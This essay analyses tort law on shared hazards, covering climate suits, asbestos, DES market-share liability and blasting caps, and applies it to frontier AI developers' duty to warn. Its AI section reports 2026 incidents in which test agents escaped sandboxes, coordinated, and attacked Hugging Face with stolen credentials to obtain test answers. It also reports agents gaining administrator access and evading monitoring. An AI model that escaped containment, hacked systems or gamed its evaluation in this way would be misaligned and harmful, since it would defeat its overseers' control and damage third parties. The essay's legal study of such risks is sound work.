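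In *Smith v Fonterra*, the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2024) relied on *Blair* and similar cases. Mike Smith, a Māori climate leader, had sued seven companies that together accounted for about a third of the country's reported greenhouse gas emissions. He said warming would damage coastal land in which he had an interest. He did not ask for money, but he asked for orders requiring the companies to reach net zero emissions by 2050.

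The companies' lawyers argued that their clients were responsible for at most 0.2 percent of the world's emissions. Columbia Law School's *Smith v Fonterra* (2024) calls this the "drop in the ocean" problem and notes that it has sometimes defeated climate claims. A lower court had thrown out Smith's case partly because it thought that all the contributors in earlier cases about combined pollution had been known and before the court. The Supreme Court found that this was not true of the river cases. A Canadian court had stopped one cannery from dumping fish waste although other canneries did the same, and a Maryland court had stopped one slaughterhouse among many. In both cases, some of those who polluted the water were not defendants.

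The judges unanimously let Smith's claim go to trial. They thought it "certainly arguable" that a polluter is liable for its own contribution regardless of what others contribute. They also thought liability could be limited, since a defendant's interference with the public's rights must be substantial and unreasonable, which would exclude people who heat their homes or drive to work.

Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I* (2026) describes the court in *Smith* as having held that contributors to a collective harm may be proportionally liable, but the judges decided only that the claim was not bound to fail, so the case is weaker authority than that description implies. They concentrated on public nuisance, which means interfering with rights everyone shares, and suggested that it might not need the strict causation test used in negligence. That suggestion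 does little to help someone suing over a negligent failure to warn. The judges also thought that a request for a court order might need less proof of causation than a claim for damages, because damages require the court to attribute a particular loss to a particular company.

### How legislatures and federal law can end such cases

Smith's trial was to begin in April 2027 and last 15 weeks, but on August 18, 2026, New Zealand's Parliament voted 67 to 53 to abolish the claim. Columbia Law School reports that in 2024 the companies had sent ministers a draft amendment and warned that the case was alarming foreign investors. Ministry of Justice officials advised against intervening during the litigation, but the government went ahead.

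The New Zealand Government's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* named Smith's case and applied to it. Nobody whose activity contributes to greenhouse gas emissions can now be liable in tort for the resulting climate change. The law covers actual and potential contributions, however small or indirect, and rules out orders and declarations as well as damages. A neighbor can still sue a factory over ash from its chimney. The law took effect on August 24. *New Zealand's Shameful Climate Tort Law* (Bookman, 2026) describes it as the first national law to rule out this kind of liability comprehensively.

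The government argued that elected politicians should set climate policy for the whole economy, instead of judges setting it one company at a time. That argument is reasonable for emission limits, but it is a poor reason to leave people who have already suffered damage without any legal claim, and the Act gave them no alternative. The US Congress had done something similar for the gun industry in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over crimes committed with their guns.

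In the United States, the main climate lawsuits accuse oil companies of deceiving the public about a danger they knew their products were creating. Some, such as Honolulu's, include claims for failure to warn. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in April 2018 for part of the cost of dealing with floods, heat waves and wildfires, on grounds including nuisance, trespass and consumer protection law. In May 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that federal law did not bar the claims. According to Legal Planet (2026), a blog by environmental law professors, no American case of this kind has reached trial.

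The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026). The main question is whether federal law precludes state claims over the effects of interstate and international emissions. The justices also added the question of whether they have jurisdiction, because the Colorado courts have not finished with the case. Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026) notes that the EPA has rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It is harder to argue that federal regulation leaves no room for state law when the federal government has withdrawn from regulating.

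The Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026, and had not ruled by early December. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reports that the justices seemed reluctant to call the suits unconstitutional but doubted whether the suits could succeed. Ford (2026) considered the outcome open in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*. Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* says a decision should come before July 2027.

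The breadth of the ruling may matter more than which side wins. Alejandro Camacho, writing for Legal Planet, thinks the Court could stop Colorado from applying its law to emissions elsewhere but let the deception claims continue, because they concern what the companies told people in Colorado. If the companies win a broad ruling, defendants in other cases could use it to argue that state tort law doesn't cover other dangers that spread across borders, and anyone suing over a different joint hazard would have to address that argument first.

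### The contributor's own share or the whole danger

Two sailors, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, served on Navy ships fitted with pumps, blowers and turbines. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work properly, but the manufacturers delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Both men developed cancer and died. Their widows sued the equipment manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger. The companies that had made the asbestos were largely bankrupt, and the Navy was generally immune from suit.

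The manufacturers replied that they had sold only bare metal. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense, six to three, in *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). According to SCOTUSblog's *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the Court held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn if its product requires the addition of a part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a company that tells its customers to add asbestos is often better placed to warn them than the company that makes the asbestos, because only the first company knows how the finished machine will work.

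The Court chose a middle course between requiring a warning whenever a manufacturer could foresee someone combining its product with a dangerous one and accepting the bare-metal defense completely, as Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues wanted. The Federalist Society notes that the majority tied its choice to maritime law, which gives sailors special protection. On land, a component supplier usually has to warn only about the component itself. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* cites a comment in the Restatement's products volume for this rule and contrasts it with *DeVries*.

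The five machines do not need each other to work, so *DeVries* does not oblige any firm to warn about all of them. Each firm created only about half a percentage point of the danger. It is much like a bystander to the other four machines, and may know little about them. If a firm discovers a faulty valve in its own machine and knows that its rivals use the same valve, common decency would require it to tell the neighbors about all five machines, but the duty based on creating a risk probably would not.

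A true warning can mislead if it covers only the firm's own share of the risk. A family told "Our machine has a 0.5 percent chance of exploding this year" might read that as the chance of losing their house, which is five times as high. The firm could avoid this by adding that other machines nearby carry similar risks.

A warning that describes one firm's hazard in isolation leaves out more when hazards multiply each other. In 1979, Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman reported on lung cancer deaths among American insulation workers. Compared with nonsmokers who had not worked with asbestos, nonsmoking asbestos workers died of lung cancer about five times as often, smokers without asbestos exposure about 11 times as often, and asbestos workers who smoked about 53 times as often. Asbestos therefore added about four times the baseline risk for a nonsmoker and 42 times for a smoker.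 An asbestos company that warned only of the increase for nonsmokers would have told smokers about less than a tenth of the risk its product added for them. Drug companies already list dangerous interactions with other companies' medicines.

### "It would happen without us"

Companies that sell weapons, dig coal or develop advanced AI often say that a competitor would take their place if they stopped. This argument has some force against the claim that a firm should have withdrawn. For example, shutting down a machine might cost its owner $2 million a year. The Hand formula requires the shutdown if it would reduce expected harm by $4.9 million, but not if rivals would fill nine-tenths of the gap, leaving a reduction of only $490,000.

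The argument that a rival would take a firm's place does not excuse the firm from taking precautions that would leave it in business. Telling the neighbors what the sensors show does not send customers to a competitor, and neither does fitting a better valve, unless the cost raises prices. The firm could object that an honest warning would scare its customers away to a less careful rival. That could happen, but the firm would need evidence, and it would be an odd defense to say that it had to hide a danger to stay in the market.

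After an explosion, a firm that argues others would have caused the harm anyway has as weak a defense as the driver who hit a pedestrian on a busy road. In *Crossley v. Lightowler* (1867), a dye works argued that the river was already so dirty that stopping its discharge would not help. Lord Chelmsford saw that this argument would let the dye works keep polluting permanently, even if the claimant later stopped all the other polluters.

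Courts take the argument that someone else would cause the harm anyway more seriously when they are asked for an order, because they do not like to make ineffective orders. In November 2024, the Hague Court of Appeal held that Shell had a duty of care to limit its emissions but refused to order a 45 percent cut, partly because someone else would take over the trade if Shell stopped reselling other companies' fuel. Columbia Law School reports that the Dutch Supreme Court heard the parties in August 2026. In 2019, the Australian judge Brian Preston was not persuaded by a company that wanted to open a coal mine and argued that other mines would supply the coal anyway. He found too little evidence that they would, and he did not think a hypothetical second mine could make the first one's damage acceptable.

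In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the EPA argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that regulating American cars would do little for the climate because emissions in China and India were growing so fast. Five of the nine justices replied that a cut in American emissions would still slow the global increase. That reasoning holds if foreign emissions would have grown anyway, but not if the American cut causes an equal increase abroad. Similarly, closing one of several firms that contribute to a hazard would not reduce the hazard if its customers moved to another firm that contributed just as much.

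A firm that argues its rivals would replace its output should have to prove it, since the firm knows its own market. Rivals rarely replace all of that output, because they need spare machines and staff, and some customers will buy less if prices rise. The argument also assumes that rivals remain free to expand. If a regulator limits all five machines at once, or the neighbors sue all five firms together, no rival can make up the lost output.

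### When one warning would have been enough

Suppose the town has an inspector who would make all five firms fit safety valves as soon as any one of them reported the danger. The valves would halve each machine's risk, cutting the total risk from 2.48 to about 1.24 percent. Once one firm had reported, a second report would achieve nothing. Under § 18 of the Third Restatement, the remaining firms could also argue that the people who needed the information already had it.

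Each firm then has an incentive to wait for somebody else to speak first. If each independently has only a 10 percent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. A firm deciding what to do should multiply the benefit of a report by the chance that the other four stay silent:

0.9⁴ × 1.24 ≈ 0.81 percentage points

At $1 billion per explosion, the report is worth about $8 million, far more than it costs. A firm that says it expected its rivals to speak would have to explain why it expected that when they rarely did.

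If all five firms stay silent and a machine explodes, each firm's silence passes the ordinary test for causation, which is that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's failure. Any one report would have brought in the inspector, and this would have prevented the explosion if the valve could have stopped it. Causation is therefore easier to prove here than for pollution, where stopping one mill would have changed nothing. A firm whose own machine did not explode could still argue that its duty covered only its own machine.

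But if the inspector would have ignored a single report and acted only on two, no firm's silence made a difference by itself. The Restatement discusses a similar case in which three people carelessly lean on a car parked at a mountain overlook, and it goes over the edge. The weight of any two was enough, so the car would have fallen even if one of them had not leaned on it. The Restatement treats all three as causes, though another section excuses someone whose contribution was trivial. A court could apply the same reasoning to five silent firms.

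A warning about a particular fault is rarely redundant. If one firm warns its neighbors about a cracked pressure tank, they don't learn whether the machine next door has one.

### When nobody knows whose product did it

An explosion often destroys the evidence. If nobody can tell which of the five machines blew up, there is a 20 percent chance that it was any given one, so the neighbors cannot prove that any particular machine was more likely than not the cause.

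In November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson when both men carelessly fired at a bird in his direction. A pellet struck him in the eye, and he could not prove which man had fired it. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), California's Supreme Court required each man to prove that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

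The rule in *Summers* suits the five machines well. The machines do not have to be identical, just as the hunters did not need identical guns. But the claimants ordinarily have to sue everyone who might have caused the harm and show that all of them were careless. If one of the five firms ran its machine with reasonable care, the explosion might have been nobody's fault, and the rule in its usual form does not apply.

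### An industry that decided not to label

Between 1955 and 1959, blasting caps injured 13 children in 12 separate accidents across ten states. A blasting cap is a small device for setting off explosives, and a child who finds one may not recognize it. The explosions had destroyed any markings that could show who made the caps. The children sued six manufacturers, nearly the whole American industry, and their trade association. They alleged the companies had considered putting warnings on individual caps and had together decided not to.

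In *Hall v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours* (1972), children injured by blasting caps sued the manufacturers and their trade association. Judge Weinstein, who later presided over the *Hamilton* trial, refused to dismiss the case. He held that the companies could be jointly liable if they had jointly controlled the risk, for example by following the same safety standards and leaving safety questions to their association. The children would have to show that one of the defendants had probably made each cap, and each company would then have to prove that it had not made it.

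*Hall* is the closest of these cases to a shared duty to warn, because the plaintiffs alleged that the industry had agreed to stay silent. The approach requires joint control of the danger but not identical products. Judge Weinstein thought it might be fair for five or ten manufacturers but unreasonable for an industry of countless small ones. His ruling let the case go forward without finding the companies liable, and later courts have rarely followed it.

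If five companies read the same studies and each decides on its own to say nothing, they have acted alike but have not jointly controlled the risk. Emails between them, or the minutes of a trade association, might show whether they decided separately or together.

### Paying by market share

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage. Years later Sindell developed a tumor, which she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, often to an identical formula, and after so long she could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. *Summers* did not help her, because she had sued only a few of the companies and the one that made the pills might not have been among them. *Hall* did not help either, because the industry was too large.

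The California Supreme Court created market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a four-to-three decision written by Justice Mosk, who later wrote *Carlin*. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it can prove that it did not make the pills that caused the injury. The court later held that a company owes only its own percentage, so victims bear the loss for any manufacturer that has gone out of business. If the five firms had equal shares of a $1 billion loss and one was bankrupt, the neighbors would receive $800 million, whereas under *Summers* they could collect the full $1 billion from the other four.

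Market share is a fair measure of blame only if the products are equally dangerous. Suppose one firm has sold 80 machines, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding, and another has sold 20, each with a one-in-100 chance. The expected number of explosions is 0.08 for the first firm and 0.2 for the second. The second firm has created about 71 percent of the danger, but it would pay only 20 percent of the damages if they were divided by market share.

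This was a large part of the problem in *Hamilton*. Guns differ, and manufacturers sold them in different ways, so a company's sales were a poor measure of how many guns it had let into the illegal market. New York's highest court had been unusually generous to DES victims. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), it made manufacturers pay according to their share of the national market, even if they could prove they had not made the pill that caused the injury, because each had created a risk to the public. But in *Hamilton* it declined to extend this rule to guns.

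Wisconsin went further in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), a case about a boy who had swallowed lead paint. The state's Supreme Court let him sue the manufacturers of white lead pigment even though they had used different formulas, because the pigments were interchangeable in use and dangerous for the same reason. It allowed a jury to divide the damages according to several factors, including how much each company knew about the danger and whether it had tried to reduce it. These factors suit products that are not identical much better than sales figures do, although they are hard for a jury to weigh. Wisconsin's legislature restricted such claims in 2011.

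### Paying for a share of the risk

English judges faced the same problem with asbestos. Several employers had exposed the same workers to it, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors could not say whose asbestos had caused the disease. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords held that a worker need only prove that an employer had carelessly and materially increased the risk of the disease. Otherwise every employer would have escaped liability by pointing to the others.

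In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, so an employer responsible for 30 percent of the exposure owed 30 percent of the damages. Victims of mesothelioma would have lost the shares owed by employers that had gone out of business, and within three months Parliament made every responsible employer liable for the full amount in mesothelioma cases. The rule in *Barker* may still apply to other diseases.

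*Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011) shows how small the added risk can be. Enid Costello had worked in the office of a factory that made steel drums, and she died of mesothelioma. Her employer was the only defendant. Asbestos in the ordinary air of the area had given her a risk of about 24 in a million, and her job raised it by 18 percent, to about 28 in a million. The chance that her job had caused the disease was therefore

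(28.4 − 24) / 28.4 ≈ 15 percent

An American court would ordinarily have rejected the claim, because something else was much more likely to have been the cause. The UK Supreme Court held the employer liable because it had materially increased her risk.

These cases do not require identical products, but Lord Hoffmann thought in *Barker* that the possible causes should at least work in the same way. Five exploding machines of different designs would probably meet that condition. The greater difficulty is that English judges have treated *Fairchild* as an exception and have been slow to extend it beyond mesothelioma and a few similar diseases.

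### Five small risks before any harm

All of these rules apply only after someone is injured. Lord Hoffmann said in *Barker* that a worker must have the disease to sue, even though he described the damage as the risk itself. So the neighbors of the five machines can't use *Summers*, *Sindell* or *Fairchild* to make anyone pay before an explosion. A German court's view that RWE might in principle owe 0.38 percent of the cost of flood protection is closer to what they need, because it divides the cost of prevention.

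They could ask for an anticipatory order, and the result might then depend on whether the judge adds the five risks together. Over 30 years, the chance that one particular machine will explode is

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14 percent

For all five machines, it is

1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 53 percent

A judge who requires an explosion to be more likely than not would refuse an order against any one firm alone. If the judge considers the five together, the neighbors have just enough proof. The river cases support adding the risks, since the Canadian court in the cannery case held that everyone whose contributions together amount to a nuisance is liable. But the fish waste was already in the water, so the judges did not have to decide whether five separate chances of a future disaster can be added too.

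## Catastrophic AI risk under these tests

Advanced AI raises a version of the five machines problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX all develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and leaders at several of these companies have said that such systems could destroy civilization. Each company can point to the other four as possible sources of the catastrophe. But part of the danger comes from models that already exist and part from systems nobody has built, and the law treats the two differently.

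### What negligence law already covers

A court could hold an AI developer to a duty of care under existing law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

They describe three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable. In the first, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user gives a released model an innocent goal, such as making money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a worm.

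The outcome of any real case is harder to predict, because courts have decided very little about general-purpose models. They may disagree about which harms a developer should have foreseen, especially when a criminal uses the model to harm someone. A judge could also treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make the developer liable without proof of carelessness, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add activities to that category.

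They also doubt that negligence law can deal with the largest disasters, partly because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm can expect to pay only

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

If liability were its only concern, it would not spend more than $5 billion to remove the risk.

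In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best foundation for AI tort liability. Most earlier scholarship on AI preferred other rules, and much of it dealt with narrower systems, such as self-driving cars. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime, and he would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries.

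The second proposal matters for a duty to warn because § 7 and § 39 of the Third Restatement cover only physical harm, defined as damage to people's bodies or to tangible property. The theft of a database may cost its owner millions of dollars without damaging anything physical, and American courts often refuse negligence damages to a stranger who has lost only money. A catastrophe that killed people would meet the definition, but most of the AI incidents reported so far might not.

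### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that can carry out a task without step-by-step instructions. The agents had to write code that could exploit each of 898 real software security flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other computers, but many agents shared a software service that OpenAI had misconfigured. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), agents used that service to exchange messages and, on July 9, to reach the public internet.

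About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. According to KQED, OpenAI explained that the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. The agents broke in using stolen credentials and other methods, and the attack lasted about two and a half days.

These facts come close to the first case that van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined two years earlier. The danger had clearly been created already, because the models existed and OpenAI was running them. OpenAI was in the same position as the owner of a working factory, who owes ordinary care under § 7, so nobody would need the continuing-risk rule.

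Hugging Face would also have been a good company to warn, because it did not know the agents were coming and could have changed its credentials if it had. OpenAI says it discovered the problem only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, OpenAI had no actual knowledge to share beforehand, but a duty to warn can also cover what a company should have known. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. A jury that believed this could find that OpenAI was careless not to warn Hugging Face. It could also decide that the real fault was poor monitoring and that a warning would have been a second-best precaution.

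California also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Once a developer knows that its agent has entered someone's system, the owner can act on a warning immediately, regardless of what experts think about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The continuing-risk rule fits better when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. If the developer later discovers that the model is much better at designing weapons than anyone thought, its earlier conduct has ended but the risk continues. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can still add safeguards or switch the model off.

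### Systems that nobody has built

Most fears of human extinction from AI concern future systems that could outthink people in nearly every field. Those systems are closer to the exploding machine that exists only on paper. A developer that plans to train one has not finished acting and still controls whether the danger will exist. For example, after Florida asked a judge to restrict its work, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

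It would therefore be difficult to argue that today's developers have already created a continuing risk of extinction merely by intending to build more powerful models. They do owe care in how they build those models, and the dangerous stage may come during training or testing, well before release.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, could blur this line. If people decide at each stage whether to continue, each decision is a new act with its own duty of care. If a developer starts a process that will continue without such decisions, the developer has already taken the step that could later cause harm. Judges would have to determine how much of the process people still controlled, and the developer may be the only party with the records.

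The characteristic-risk limit in § 39 probably makes little difference here. Unauthorized hacking is a characteristic risk of testing a model's ability to hack, and loss of control is an obvious risk of building systems that act independently and may become more capable than the people supervising them. A defendant could argue that human extinction is not a characteristic risk of writing software, but that describes the relevant activity too generally.

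### From less than one percent to one in four

There is no count of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. It was 10 percent when the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

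*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports lower figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38 percent. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but their estimates ended up almost as far apart as they had started.

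Their later record gives some reason to distrust the lower figure. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025. People who expect slow progress also tend to expect less danger, though being wrong about mathematics doesn't make them wrong about extinction. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026.

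Individual experts differ even more. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with him, called the threat "complete B.S." In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. That phrase covers more than extinction, so his estimate and the tournament's measure different things.

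This spread matters less under the Hand formula than one might expect. If the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the annual risk is about one in 20,000. In the earlier example, a $100,000 warning that removed a thousandth of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction was worth $80 million a year. At one in 20,000, the same warning is worth about $4 billion a year. Even if a judge divided the superforecasters' estimate by ten thousand, the warning would be worth about $400,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so silence would still fail the test.

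But a warning has no value if it changes nothing, so a defendant would do better to argue that the warning would not help than to dispute whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 25 percent.

Another weakness of the estimates as evidence is that a survey shows what experts believe but not why they believe it, which a court would also want to know. Under *Carlin*, a drug company could defend itself by showing that a suspected danger was too speculative at the time. An AI developer would struggle to call the danger a fringe belief when the typical researcher in its own field puts its probability at one in twenty, but it could still argue that these numbers are guesses about machines that don't exist. Half of the disagreement may be about what those machines will be like.

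### What the incidents add

The events of 2026 are a different kind of evidence because they actually happened. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *Hollis*, Dow Corning could not excuse its silence by saying it did not know why its implants were rupturing. By the same reasoning, an AI developer in a similar position could not excuse its silence by saying it was unable to explain its agents' behavior.

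The number 80 does not give a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests the company ran, and one loss of control may be far more serious than another. According to California, OpenAI also removes some safeguards when it experiments on models. A test model's failures may therefore exaggerate the danger from the version that customers use, and they are much better evidence about the danger of the testing itself.

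They also bear on a larger catastrophe, though only on part of it. For AI to escape human control and kill very large numbers of people, it would have to get out of its developer's systems (E), avoid being stopped (A) and then be able to cause mass death (M). The probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(E) × P(A | E) × P(M | E and A)

Suppose a judge had put these at 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, which multiply to one in a million. After July 2026, the judge might treat escape as nearly certain to happen at some point, which raises the first figure to almost 1, and might raise the second to one in two. The product would then be about one in 2,000, roughly five hundred times higher, even though the judge had learned nothing about mass death.

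Raising the first figure seems justified. Agents left their sandboxes, coordinated with hundreds of others and kept going for days before OpenAI noticed. California also alleges that a swarm of agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. This is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because a developer needs those systems to regain control. Raising the second figure is harder to justify. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and made it public, and the agents were apparently after test answers. A system trying to stay outside human control might behave quite differently from one trying to get a high score, and might be harder to catch.

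Experts disagree most about the third figure, and stolen credentials are poor evidence for it. A claimant would need other evidence, such as tests of whether a model can help design a biological weapon. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected the complaint about the particle collider because it lacked a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. A claimant who could document escape and evasion would have a much stronger case than that complainant, but would still need to explain how they would lead to catastrophe.

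### Statements that prove knowledge and give a warning

Four nonprofit groups suing the frontier developers have relied heavily on statements by the developers' leaders. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote Amodei's 25 percent estimate and Elon Musk of SpaceX's comment on AI's potential for "civilization destruction". They also quote Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which says that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

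Used this way, the statements prove that the companies knew of the danger. Courts generally let a claimant use a company's own words against it, and a developer that has published a paper about the destruction of humanity can hardly claim that it had not considered the possibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that developers' acknowledgments of possible misuse would help to show that the misuse was foreseeable.

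Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than others. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, so it doesn't show what the company had learned from its models. He has long joked about the apocalypse, and a jury might take this remark as a joke too. Amodei's estimate is a forecast about the whole world, including what other companies and governments do. Neither statement shows that a particular developer knew of a particular defect, as Dow knew about its ruptured implants. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, as quoted in the nonprofits' complaint, mentioned concerns about misuse and loss of control but gave no probability.

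Developers can use the same statements in their defense. Under § 18, a failure to warn is negligent only if the people at risk can be expected not to know of the danger. If the heads of AI companies repeatedly tell newspapers that their products might end the world, they have arguably given the warning already. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high. A label reading "This technology may be catastrophic" would probably add little.

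If a claimant uses public statements to prove that the defendant knew of a danger, the defendant can argue that the public knew of it too. This argument is sound for the general danger that advanced AI might escape human control. It is much weaker for facts about a particular company's models, which a listener cannot infer from a number like 25 percent.

A warning can also lose its force if the company keeps reassuring people. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that a drug company had canceled out the printed warnings on an antibiotic by promoting it so heavily. California makes a similar factual allegation against OpenAI, saying the company warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost ten years while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).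 Someone who heard both messages could reasonably conclude that AI was dangerous in general but that OpenAI had its own models under control, and the belief about OpenAI's models is the one that mattered to Hugging Face.

It also matters whom a company is addressing. In a November 2026 filing for the sale of its shares, Anthropic said that an AI catastrophe could be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The nonprofits quote this statement, but companies put such passages in share documents to protect themselves from claims by investors who later lose money. Few of the other people at risk will read these documents, and those who do will not learn how to protect themselves.

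### What outsiders do not know

The clearest gap between what a developer knows and what the public knows is the number of incidents. According to YAC News, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control when it told California about more than 80, so at most a third were public. The company may have had good reasons to leave some out, because reports of harmless laboratory failures are of little use to anyone. But outsiders cannot tell whether the other incidents were harmless without a description of them.

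A company could keep other information internal for longer. It may have tested whether an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen. It may know that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or that its monitoring system misses certain kinds of misconduct. Staff may have objected to a release. Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and concealed serious risks from ChatGPT's users, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. That suit is mostly about harm to individual users, but the allegation would matter just as much legally in a case about a larger danger.

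How a company monitors its models is a good example of a fact that outsiders could use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or simply instruct the models to behave (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). A regulator or an insurer who learned that a particular company had nobody watching its models could demand a change. A member of the public could do little except perhaps complain to the regulator.

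Officials have found it hard to get such facts voluntarily. On August 3, 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California issued subpoenas and says it received blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this account and told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, and had notified the affected organizations.

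OpenAI has argued in another case that it had no duty to warn. A woman suing in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A developer may therefore say that one danger was too specific for it to foresee and that another is too widely known to need a warning. Both defenses can be right, but neither covers a fact that the company has found in its own test results and told nobody about.

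### Five developers and one hazard

OpenAI complained that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If the others are equally careless, OpenAI can fairly object to the attorney general's priorities, but their carelessness is a poor defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tugs did not carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

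The nonprofits object to developers treating their work "as inevitable", or arguing that a rival would do it anyway. They have largely avoided this argument by suing five companies at once, though developers in China and elsewhere would remain free to continue. The argument does not weaken a duty to tell Hugging Face that agents are on their way.

Developers that try to solve the problem together can face antitrust claims. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. If they did make such an agreement, a future claimant could also cite it as some evidence of the joint control that mattered in *Hall*, the blasting-cap case. An agreement to share warnings would be easier to defend under antitrust law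 because it would not reduce what the companies sell.

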